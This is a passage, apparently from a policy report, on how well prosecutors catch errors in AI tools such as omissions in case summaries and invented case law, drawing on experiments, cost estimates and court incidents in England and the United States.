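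People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. The evidence therefore does not show that careful human readers are worse at catching omissions than errors. The greater difficulty for a prosecutor is the amount of material to search.

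Software can narrow the search by pointing to passages that a summary may have left out. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians. Without its flags, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With them, the share covered during the review rose to 79.0% with no increase in review time, although clinicians themselves detected only 60.3%. The system helped least with very short summaries of long documents, where a prosecutor would need it most. In those cases it flagged between 62% and 72% of the source sentences, which leaves the reviewer with most of the reading.

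Checkers also disagree about what counts as an omission. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a tool had found in 25 AI summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but the two agreed on only 71. Two prosecutors could easily disagree in the same way about whether a summary should include a vague threat. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in three commercial AI note-takers, concludes that finding such failures is still mainly a human reviewer's job.

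### What a better check costs

Suppose an office uses AI to summarise 10,000 files a year, and 3% of the summaries omit something material. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example unless it names a source. The number of files with an undetected omission is:

errors left = files × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Of 300 faulty summaries, 240 remain if prosecutors only read the summaries and catch 20% of the omissions, and 60 remain if they check the sources and catch 80%. Checking the sources takes an extra 35 minutes a file, or about 5,800 hours a year, which is the work of three or four full-time lawyers. Prosecutors find 180 more omissions this way than by reading alone, which works out to roughly 32 hours for each additional omission.

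Thirty-two hours is a lot of time to spend on one omission, but a wrong charge can waste more if the case collapses at trial, and the accused may have spent months in custody by then. The time spent per omission also depends heavily on the error rate.

| Summaries with a material omission | Errors left after reading | Errors left after source checks | Hours per extra omission found |
|---|---|---|---|
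| 0.5% | 40 | 10 | 194 |
| 3% | 240 | 60 | 32 |
| 30% | 2,400 | 600 | 3 |

In the case shown in the last row, the office should stop using the tool, even though the check seems well worth the effort. The EDPS says that human oversight is no substitute for a sound system, and that a system that needs frequent human correction should not be in use.

An office can't reliably guess which row applies to it, and a figure borrowed from another study could be wrong for that office by a factor of ten. The omission rates that Bedi and colleagues collected for medical summaries range from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in evaluations of whole patient encounters, partly because researchers count omissions differently.

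The 80% catch rate may also be too high. If prosecutors did only as well as the clinicians who worked without flags, about 150 faulty summaries would remain after the same hours of work. We also can't tell from these figures whether AI does worse than people who summarise files by hand. If the old method left 100 files a year with a material omission, using AI would lower that number if prosecutors checked the summaries against the sources, but raise it if they only read them.

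### Can an office scale its checks to the stakes?

Checking an AI summary against its sources can cancel the time the summary saves. If the summary saves a prosecutor 30 minutes and the check takes 35, the office loses five minutes on every file. Thorne accepts that checking every significant claim uses up some of the time saved, but says this may be necessary to keep someone responsible for the evidence. This is a good reason to check the output of a tool the office already uses, but not to adopt a tool that saves no time after checking.

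Prosecution offices can match the level of checking to the stakes. The EDPS wants oversight to be proportionate to the risk, with lighter arrangements for lower-risk uses, and Pizarro Zúñiga similarly ties the level of control to the potential impact on people's rights. A quick check is enough for a letter confirming the date of a hearing, but a summary that may decide whether someone goes to prison needs a search of the evidence and perhaps an independent assessment by a second prosecutor.

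Limiting source checks to the most serious files saves less than it may appear to. If the office performs source checks on the 2,000 most serious files and only reads the other 8,000 summaries, the time required falls from 5,800 hours to about 1,170. But if omissions are spread evenly, 204 faulty summaries remain, compared with 240 when nobody performs source checks. Each extra omission found still takes 32 hours, so checking is no more efficient. The office still has a good reason to prioritise these files, because doing so protects the people with the most to lose.

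Efficiency improves only if the office checks the files where the tool fails most. Suppose half of the 300 omissions are in those 2,000 files, because serious cases tend to have long phone records. Prosecutors would then find 90 extra omissions instead of 36 in the same 1,170 hours, at about 13 hours each. To plan these checks, the office needs to know the error rate for each task and each type of material. A tool that summarises witness statements well may do badly with text messages. Without separate figures, prosecutors cannot tell from a phrase such as COPFS's "where necessary" which material they need to check.

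Measuring the omission rate is simple but laborious. The office can take a random sample of files and have experienced prosecutors list the material facts before they see the AI summary. They then check whether the summary includes each fact, much as Fox and colleagues had their systems do. The sample must be fairly large. If the true omission rate is 3%, a pilot with 30 files has a 40% chance of finding no omissions. With 400 files, the office would expect to find about 12 and could place the rate between 1.5% and 5%. It would have to repeat the measurement after a significant change to the model, because the old rate might no longer apply.

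The office also needs to know how many errors its prosecutors catch. Their rate of agreement with the tool is too ambiguous to show this, even when it is high. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that police officers using VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, agreed with it 95% of the time. Planted errors are more informative, and the EDPS's checklist recommends them where they would not affect the people concerned. A prosecution office could remove a material fact from the summary of a closed case, give the summary to prosecutors as an exercise and count how many notice the omission.

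If offices use the AI summary to decide which cases are simple enough to skip closer checking, an omission in the summary can both cause an error and keep the file from being checked. The pub fight, for example, looks simple when the summary omits the message about "sorting out" the suspect. It would be safer to select files by facts that do not depend on the summary, such as the offence, whether the suspect is in custody, the volume of phone data, and whether the suspect claimed self-defence in the police interview.

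Review can also be scaled down only so far. A random audit can measure how well a system works, but it finds mistakes after the fact and does nothing for a person whose file was not in the sample. The ICO rejects spot checks as meaningful involvement for a similar reason. If its criteria carry over to prosecutors, an office may vary how much of the evidence a prosecutor opens before charging someone, but in every case the prosecutor must consider the relevant evidence and be free to reach a different result from the system's.

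## How well do people catch the errors of AI systems they supervise?

Very little of the research on how people supervise AI involves prosecutors. The exception is research on race-blind charging in California, where prosecutors decide cases from police reports edited by software. The best experiments studied judges, benefits officials, law students or recruiters, so their results may not hold in a prosecution office. In several of these studies, people overruled the machine quite often, but they were much worse at doing so in the right cases. The debate is mostly about automation bias, the tendency to defer to the machine too readily.

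### Working with language models

The largest field experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 judges in Pakistan's trial courts into three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that retrieves from Pakistani statutes and case law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the control group received only the general course. Districts with more judges in the group trained to use JudgeGPT resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly.

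Appeals are a weak measure of how many of the assistant's mistakes the judges caught, because a losing party has to notice a mistake and be able to afford to contest it. The effect of the training is more informative. It moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take much work to verify, and towards tasks such as improving and summarising text. But a summary of material the user has not read is still hard to verify.

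In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with eight Colorado officials who decide claims for unemployment benefit. These officials often have to send follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. For the study, they used old claims and alternated weekly between writing the questions alone and writing them with the model, which suggested topics and drafted the text. Quality reviewers then compared pairs of the resulting 788 drafts without knowing which ones involved AI.

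All eight officials called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds a draft, which was not statistically significant, and the reviewers saw no significant difference in quality. In complex cases, the time spent editing the model's draft offset the time saved in producing it. The reviewers tended to prefer the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, though on only 90 comparisons. But they also preferred what the officials wrote unaided during the trial to the original questions, by 56% to 26%. The officials may have been unusually good, or they may have taken more care because they had time and knew they were being watched. A prosecution office that surveyed its staff after a pilot and compared the results with old files could therefore credit the software with an improvement that had other causes.

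The tool helped two officials who said it often gave them new topics. Their unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool.

An experiment at the University of Minnesota suggests that revising with AI may do the most harm to the work of the strongest lawyers. About 100 law students completed a series of legal tasks, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Those who used AI to synthesise the legal sources did 50% to 70% better at that task, and they still did better at the next one, which everybody completed without AI. In the final stage, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved, but some of the strong ones got worse. The students who wrote the strong memos presumably knew enough to reject bad edits, but some accepted them anyway. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the blog Midwest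 Frontier AI, and a newer one might make fewer bad edits.

People can also notice something odd in an AI's output and assume it is correct. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), a very small study, professional journalists used AI to turn articles into short video scripts. In one script, a character offered to start "training my own railings", a meaningless phrase. When an editor asked about it, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." A prosecutor who meets unfamiliar slang in a summary of phone messages could easily make the same assumption.

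### Judges who overrule risk scores

Research on human oversight began with much simpler software. Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence if released before trial. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best-known scoring tools, calculates its score from nine weighted factors. Researchers can later see what released defendants did, so these scores are easier to study than a summary or a legal opinion.

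*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on judges' use of risk scores and found no evidence of over-reliance on the scores, which had at most modest effects on decisions. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the Public Safety Assessment 70% of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score. Judges also often overrode recommendations in other studies, and in one of them the scores' influence declined over time.

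But frequent overrides help only if the overridden scores are wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail decisions in an American city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult, while the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The sample included only 62 judges, so these patterns are tentative. In a separate study of sentencing, overrides were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, so discretion may have introduced a bias that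 the recommendation did not have.

Recommendations can also influence judges who do not find them convincing. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake, because the judge can point to the algorithm if the defendant reoffends. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) describe a similar mechanism in a theoretical model, where a recommendation becomes a default and departing from it carries a penalty. The average effect across all cases can still be modest, since most cases are not marginal.

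Prosecutors have similar incentives. One who drops a case that a tool recommended charging will be open to severe criticism if the suspect then attacks somebody, while one who follows the recommendation has an excuse.

The reassuring finding on over-reliance applies less well to prosecutors. A bail judge who receives a score also sees the charges and hears the lawyers, and so has other grounds for disagreeing with it. A prosecutor who has read only an AI summary has no other knowledge of the evidence on which to base a disagreement.

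### When people know the advice discriminates

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers do better when warned about a tool's specific flaw. The study involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked each professional to choose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a trust game for money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

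A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic model still changed the results. Professionals deciding alone had somewhat favoured women, but those using the generic model favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

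Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That fits the low rate of agreement, but even weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of the bias, to women's disadvantage. The experiment also gave participants a reason to follow the generic model, which predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one in the researchers' tests. Some may have knowingly accepted discrimination in return for better pay. In follow-up interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A prosecution office that warns staff about a biased tool but still judges them by the number of cases they finish should expect similar behaviour.

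The researchers could detect the model's influence because they had a comparison group, but an accused person who suspects that a prosecutor deferred to an AI system has only one decision to examine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's general law on AI, notes that proving automation bias requires knowing what the decision would have been without it, and concludes that expert testimony is the only viable way to prove it for now.

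### Green's objection

Findings like these led the researcher Ben Green to argue that governments should stop treating human oversight as their main protection. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), his survey of 41 policies, argues that people are generally unable to do the checking the policies expect of them, and that by assuming otherwise, the policies legitimise faulty tools without fixing them. An agency can buy questionable software and add a human reviewer, and both the agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

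Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. That justification would then have to be open to public review and approved through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool. A prosecution service would have to test whether prosecutors notice what a summary leaves out before relying on them to do so.

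Later research supports Green's first criticism, though for a reason other than automation bias. The bail judges were willing to overrule the algorithm, but most did so badly. The Joint Research Centre has also moved closer to Green's view. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), it says individual oversight is insufficient and calls for technical measures, clear rules on overriding and continuous monitoring of results.

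*Better together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, argues for keeping people involved even if machines could one day do all the checking, because their involvement is "a normative and political choice". This does not really conflict with Green's argument, since a prosecutor who has to answer for a charging decision may still be poor at finding the tool's mistakes. The problem arises when an office presents that prosecutor's involvement as proof that its software is safe.

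The practical objections to Green's proposal are stronger. Approval takes time, and evidence about one version of a language model may not hold for the next. A demand for proof could also keep a worse human practice in place, since prosecutors don't have to prove that their current way of reading files works. But the tests don't have to be large. The Colorado trial involved eight officials and a few months of part-time work, and it showed that enthusiasm for the tool was a poor guide to its benefits.

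### Do better review procedures help?

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's. This stops them from simply copying it, but may also make them stubborn. In one laboratory study in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, either recording their own view first or seeing the AI's first. Those who recorded their own first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. That drawback may be acceptable for a charging recommendation, because the prosecutor has already done the independent thinking that the law requires. But recording a view first doesn't help with a summary, since a prosecutor who hasn't read the messages has no view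 to record.

Some evidence supports linking to sources, though mostly as a way to improve what the tool writes. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave law students six legal tasks and found that Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves from legal sources, improved their work without adding hallucinations. This does not show that the students opened the sources. Readers also can't check a source they can't open, and Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that limited free access to judgments restricts what both people and AI checkers can verify.

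A tool's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a link to the source. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three systems on 60 questions of Indian contract law, including recent changes to the statute. Meta AI made confident errors in 31.7% of cases and rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. ChatGPT, using GPT-5.2, made confident errors in four cases (6.7%). An office that told prosecutors to check only low-confidence answers would have missed all of these confident errors.

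A second reader helps if they miss different errors from the first. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, which fits the earlier findings on clinical notes. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a set of checkers that flagged everything would also have scored well. In a prosecution office, a colleague who reads the same summary is likely to miss the same omission, so the second reader should start from the evidence.

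Planted errors are a well-established way to measure how well a checker catches mistakes. It is less clear that they make people more alert, and prosecutors might simply learn to recognise the artificial ones. Feedback on real misses could plausibly help too, but there is similarly little evidence that it does. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for it because they could not tell whether their decisions had been right, and EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. Neither the request nor the recommendation shows whether people then improve. Feedback would also be very uneven for prosecutors, who may see a weak case they charged collapse in court but will rarely hear about a strong case they dropped because a summary was incomplete.

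### Race-blind charging

California law has required a procedure of this kind since 2025. Prosecutors must make a first charging decision from a version of the police report with race, names and skin colour removed. They then read the full report and must document any change to their decision, as *Justice without Sight?* explains. Offices may exclude certain crimes, such as homicides and hate crimes, if they publish the exclusions and the reasons for them.

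The idea came from a pilot in Yolo County with Stanford University's Computational Policy Lab. The current software, bc2, uses a language model to find the narrative in a police report and replace the relevant details with neutral labels such as "Victim 3". *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The software controls what the prosecutor sees but leaves the decision to the prosecutor and makes no recommendation.

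The researchers, who also developed bc2, tested it on 1,067 police reports from across the United States. They used a stronger language model to look for details that bc2 had missed, and corrected its results using a sample that people had checked. In 30% of reports, the first version of bc2 left in at least one detail it should have removed. For example, it missed abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. After revisions the figure fell to 6.7%, or 3.3% counting only the details that the law requires offices to remove.

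Prosecution offices, by contrast, reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of the reports they processed in 2025. This is the closest figure here to a measure of how often prosecutors catch an AI system's errors, and it may mean that they overlooked most of them or did not report them. But the comparison is rough because the researchers chose longer reports that were likely to mention race, their checker flagged some borderline details, and the offices may have counted errors differently.

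Even a perfect redaction leaves clues to a suspect's race. Walia and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often someone shown two cases from the same county, one with a white suspect and one with a non-white suspect, could tell which was which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right about 82% of the time with the information in the original report, 70% with only the legally required redactions, and 63% with bc2, which also removes locations, hairstyles and eye colour. Experienced prosecutors may be better or worse at this than the model.

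Whether the procedure changes charging decisions is still unknown. The researchers planned a randomised trial with up to a dozen prosecution offices in Missouri, Washington and California, according to *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, an article from the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures. In September 2026 Walia and colleagues wrote that they had recently finished the trial, but gave no results.

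The Yolo County district attorney, Jeff Reisig, told GCN (2021) that his prosecutors were not changing their minds after learning the suspect's race. Race may not have affected them, or they may have been reluctant to abandon a decision they had already recorded. The effect may also be small because there is less bias to remove than the law's supporters feared. Hoekstra, Oh and Tangvatcharapong (2025), in *Are Juries Racially Discriminatory?*, studied grand juries, in which citizens decide whether charges go ahead, and found that racial bias explained at most 0.3% of the gap in felony convictions between Black and white people. The evidence on prosecutors is mixed.

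Whatever the trial's results, the design has an advantage over an AI summary because the labels show prosecutors where something is missing, and the law requires them to read the full report before the decision is final.

### Do better models make oversight easier?

On some legal questions, models already do better than the people who would supervise them. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time in an experiment designed for judges, who did so 52% of the time. A reviewer who overruled such a model would usually make the result worse. But the experiment supplied the facts, and in a prosecution the errors in AI summaries are often factual.

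For a yes-or-no recommendation, simple arithmetic shows how good a reviewer has to be. Overrides reduce the total number of errors only if

error rate × share of wrong recommendations corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of right recommendations overturned

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a tool's wrong recommendations. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer does more harm than good by overturning more than about 5.6% of the correct recommendations. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%. Few of the bail judges would have met that standard.

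Rare errors are also harder to spot. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated baggage scans missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A prosecutor who reads ten summaries a week from a tool that omits something material from 0.5% of them will see a faulty summary about once every 20 weeks, and may never find out that it was faulty.

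Not all errors become rarer with newer models. *Legal Hallucination* compared eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting tasks and found that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has released several models since, so the rate may have changed. The newer models in the study also cited more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check even when they are real.

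Better models should still leave fewer undetected errors. If the share of faulty summaries in 10,000 files fell from 3% to 0.3%, and the share of those faults that prosecutors catch fell from 50% to 20%, the number of undetected errors would drop from 150 to 24. But the prosecutors' checks would prevent only six errors instead of 150, and would take just as long. An office in that position would probably do better to stop asking everyone to reread every summary, and to spend the time searching the original evidence in cases where an omission could change the charge.

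## How did invented case law get past prosecutors' own checks?

Since 2025, prosecutors in England and the United States have relied on court cases that do not exist, sometimes after several lawyers had handled the document. Invented case law should be one of the easiest AI errors for prosecutors to catch. A lawyer can check whether a case exists in about a minute by typing its name or number into a legal database, whereas finding what a summary of phone messages leaves out can take hours.

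### The duty to check

The main English ruling on invented case law is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), in which the High Court dealt with two incidents together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim against a council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. The court said that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, so a prosecutor cannot pass responsibility for a citation to the colleague who supplied it.

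A court that finds a breach can publicly criticise the lawyer, make them pay costs, strike out the case or refer them to a professional regulator. The senior judge in the case warned that the most serious responses are contempt proceedings and referral to the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The court's choice depends partly on whether the lawyer immediately gives a full and truthful explanation.

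### Two invented cases in an extradition appeal

When another country seeks someone's extradition from England, CPS lawyers usually argue that country's case in court. Romania wanted Andreea-Maria Tobosaru back to serve four months for selling fireworks without a licence. Extradition in such cases requires a sentence of at least four months, and only one of the items she sold, a box of 20 firecrackers, would have made her guilty of an offence in England. Her lawyers argued that the court should count only the part of the sentence for that box, which was three months at most. A 2008 House of Lords decision, *Pilecki*, required courts to look at the total sentence instead, so the appeal depended on whether *Pilecki* still applied.

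In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026), the CPS cited several cases to support its argument. Two of them, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, did not exist. The judge, Sweeting, explained what happened in a postscript to his ruling.

| Date | Document or event | What happened to the two invented cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | CPS grounds of opposition | They appear for the first time |
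| 12 June 2025 | Submissions by junior counsel, a barrister acting for Romania | They appear again |
| 18 September 2025 | A judge reads the papers and gives permission to appeal | Nobody notices them |
| 2 February 2026 | Skeleton argument (the written outline for the hearing) by junior and leading counsel | They disappear without explanation |
| 3 February 2026 | Email from Tobosaru's side to the CPS | Her lawyers report that they cannot find them |
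| 10 February 2026 | Hearing | Neither side relies on them |
| 3 March 2026 | Letter from a Chief Crown Prosecutor to the court | The CPS says they probably came from AI |
| 9 June 2026 | Second CPS letter | The CPS corrects its account of who noticed |

Junior counsel, not the lawyer at the CPS, wrote the second document. The judgment does not explain why junior counsel repeated the citations, but they probably looked safe because the CPS had already used them in a formal document. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks false citations, wrote in a commentary quoted in Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* that when material has appeared more than once, later readers may assume someone has checked it. The permission judge had even less reason to look the cases up, since the only question at that stage was whether the appeal was arguable.

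One internal check eventually worked. About eight months after the first document, junior counsel told the CPS that the two cases could not be found, shortly before Tobosaru's lawyers raised the same problem. The skeleton argument then left the cases out. This kept them out of the hearing, but the court learned only from Tobosaru's lawyers that two earlier documents were wrong.

In its March letter, the CPS said the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer had not properly checked the document before filing it. AI may have been the immediate source, but the "operative cause" was the human failure to verify. This correctly identifies who was responsible, and it matches *Ayinde*, but it does not fully explain the failure. The reviewing lawyer may have been short of time, trusted the tool or assumed that whoever wrote the draft had looked the cases up, and each problem needs a different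 remedy. The postscript also does not identify the AI tool or mention whether the CPS had approved it.

The letter also wrongly told the court that counsel had not noticed the error until the other side raised it, and the judge repeated this in his draft judgment. The CPS had to correct the statement and apologise again. There is no suggestion that AI caused this second error, but much like the first, it passed from a CPS document into someone else's text.

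Senior managers reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer to find out whether the problem went further. They found no similar issues and judged the lawyer's work to be of a good standard. If those cases are typical, the true rate of such issues could still be nearly 4%. More importantly, the review covered only one lawyer, so it could not show how often other CPS lawyers file citations without looking them up. The CPS also reminded its extradition lawyers of their duties, shared the lessons more widely and concluded that the risk of recurrence was low.

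Sweeting relied on real authorities to dismiss the appeals, and he accepted the apology. Legal Futures found no indication that he had applied the *Ayinde* guidance on whether to take further action.

### An invented case in a decision to prosecute

On 21 April 2026, seven weeks after the CPS's letter, a senior crown prosecutor in another case decided to continue the prosecution of a boy accused of raping his seven-year-old sister when he was 11. The boy's solicitors had asked for a review of the decision to charge him. The prosecutor's written record of the new decision referred three times to *R v J*, a supposed Court of Appeal ruling from 2024 that does not exist. A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

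Unlike the invented cases in the extradition appeal, which were in documents that the other side received, this one was in the CPS's own reasons for prosecuting a child. The boy's lawyers did not see those reasons until 7 October 2026, after they had begun a judicial review (a challenge to the lawfulness of an official decision). They then discovered that the case did not exist. By 15 October the prosecutor had made a witness statement calling the citation an error. She had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009, which confirmed that children aged 10 to 13 can no longer escape conviction by arguing that they did not know their act was seriously wrong.

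The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles in the record could not be found in *R v JTB*, contradicted CPS guidance and were wrong in law. The two High Court judges acknowledged the criticisms of the prosecutor's statement and called the matter "unsatisfactory", as Rose reported. They did not say what was wrong with the explanation or how the citation had got into the record. Naming a different case does not settle how it got there, because a slip of memory does not easily produce a year and a case number for a ruling that does not exist.

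The judges still upheld the decision, because its lawfulness depended on the principles the prosecutor had applied and not on the case she had cited for them. The boy's barrister agreed that the principles were what mattered and that several of them were uncontroversial. The court had already rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others, so it found this ground of challenge unarguable. It also dismissed the two grounds that it did allow to proceed.

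This is a reasonable test of whether a decision is lawful, but a poor test of whether anyone checked it properly. A prosecutor who cites an invented case for a correct rule got the law right by luck, and one who keeps doing so will eventually cite a wrong rule. Brian Flanagan, a law professor who studies judges' use of AI, told the Guardian that using a non-existent source to argue for prosecuting a child was "a serious failure", a view that is consistent with the court's reasoning.

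The published accounts do not describe what the Chief Crown Prosecutor checked before confirming the decision, but a second reviewer could miss an invented case. An experienced lawyer reading the record would have recognised several of its principles as correct, and so would have had little reason to look up the cases cited for them. Legal knowledge therefore makes this kind of error harder to catch, unless reviewers are instructed to open every case cited. A careful reviewer who considers only whether the decision is right may never check the sources.

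EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) notes that the judgment does not mention AI. The claim that AI was involved comes from the Guardian, which reported that the prosecutor is understood to have searched the internet and got an AI summary containing the false details. The CPS told the newspaper that the error came from legal research on the internet, and that one lesson was to cite case law only from trusted legal sources.

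If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor may never have chosen to use AI. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the ordinary results, so a lawyer can receive one without opening an approved tool or anything they think of as AI. The CPS requires a person to check AI output for accuracy, but that rule is of little use to someone who doesn't realise that a search result is AI output. The office's records of its approved tools would show nothing unusual either. The lesson about trusted sources works better here because prosecutors can follow it without knowing whether AI was involved.

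### Six briefs in Nevada County

The longest series of known false citations by prosecutors comes from Nevada County, a small county in California. Santina, White and colleagues (2026), in *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, list six faulty briefs in four cases. They represent one of the defendants, so this is one side's account, but the district attorney's office has conceded that the citations bear "all the markings" of AI hallucinations.

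The first brief, dated 8 August 2025, contained invented quotations from four cases. Five days later, a different prosecutor filed a brief that cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions. By the defence lawyers' count, only one of the 12 citations was both real and entirely accurate. Several of the errors in the two briefs were invented quotations or rulings attributed to real cases. To find those errors, a prosecutor would have had to read the cases rather than just confirm that they existed.

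At a hearing on 28 August, the trial court told the office's second-in-command about the false citations in the first brief and warned her about AI hallucinations. She says the office immediately told its prosecutors not to rely on AI and ordered them to check their past filings. But a week later, the prosecutor who wrote the second brief asked the Court of Appeal to keep a man in jail before his trial, and cited three more cases that did not exist. The citation for one of those cases led to a ruling on whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. Prosecutors filed at least four faulty briefs after the warning. According to Santina and colleagues, prosecutors have never identified one of these briefs themselves, and the trial court or defence lawyers found them all.

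For months, the office denied that AI was to blame. The second-in-command told the defence lawyers that their accusation was unethical. The prosecutor who wrote most of the briefs gave other explanations, including having too many browser tabs open.

That prosecutor has since left the office, and in August 2026 she gave a different account in a sworn declaration, which CalMatters reported. She said the second-in-command had urged prosecutors to use AI without any policy or training, and had refused to let her report the mistakes to the court immediately. She said she had used AI to edit her documents and did not know it could insert citations to nonexistent cases. She made these claims while arguing against sanctions for herself, and said she cannot be certain which errors came from AI, her own drafting or the effects of an illness.

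Her account of the editing is plausible. It implies that a lawyer who checks every citation in a draft, then asks a language model to improve the wording, may file citations that nobody has checked, so the check has to come after the last change.

The office says it reviewed 18 months of its briefs and found only minor citation problems, with no pattern of AI errors. Santina and colleagues object that the office did not explain how it conducted the review or sorted the errors. They also object that it had previously given innocent explanations for errors it now concedes look like AI hallucinations. An outside lawyer could settle much of this dispute by rechecking the citations.

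The Court of Appeal twice refused to impose sanctions but ordered a new bail hearing for the jailed man, according to the ABA Journal. On 14 January 2026, the California Supreme Court overturned the refusal and required the district attorney to explain why the court should not sanction him, as Mealey's *California Top Court Wants DA's Explanation For Possible AI Errors* (2026) reported. In August, a year after the first brief, the Court of Appeal announced it would appoint a referee to take evidence, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*.

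### A quicker sanction in Kenosha County

On 6 February 2026, a judge in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, sanctioned the district attorney, the county's chief prosecutor, over a filing that opposed a defence request to dismiss a burglary case. The judge struck the filing because it contained false citations and did not disclose the use of AI, according to FOX6's *Kenosha County DA sanctioned; AI use called into question*. The local court's policy required that disclosure, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenosha County (Wisconsin) DA Sanctioned for AI Hallucinations* (2026) noted.

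At the same hearing, the judge dismissed the charges against both defendants. Court records cited by Lake Geneva News give the ground as a lack of probable cause at the preliminary hearing, where the prosecution has to show enough evidence to go to trial. One of the defence lawyers said the AI error was not the reason for the dismissal, CBS News reported.

### What the counts can show

Any count of invented citations depends on how people find them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

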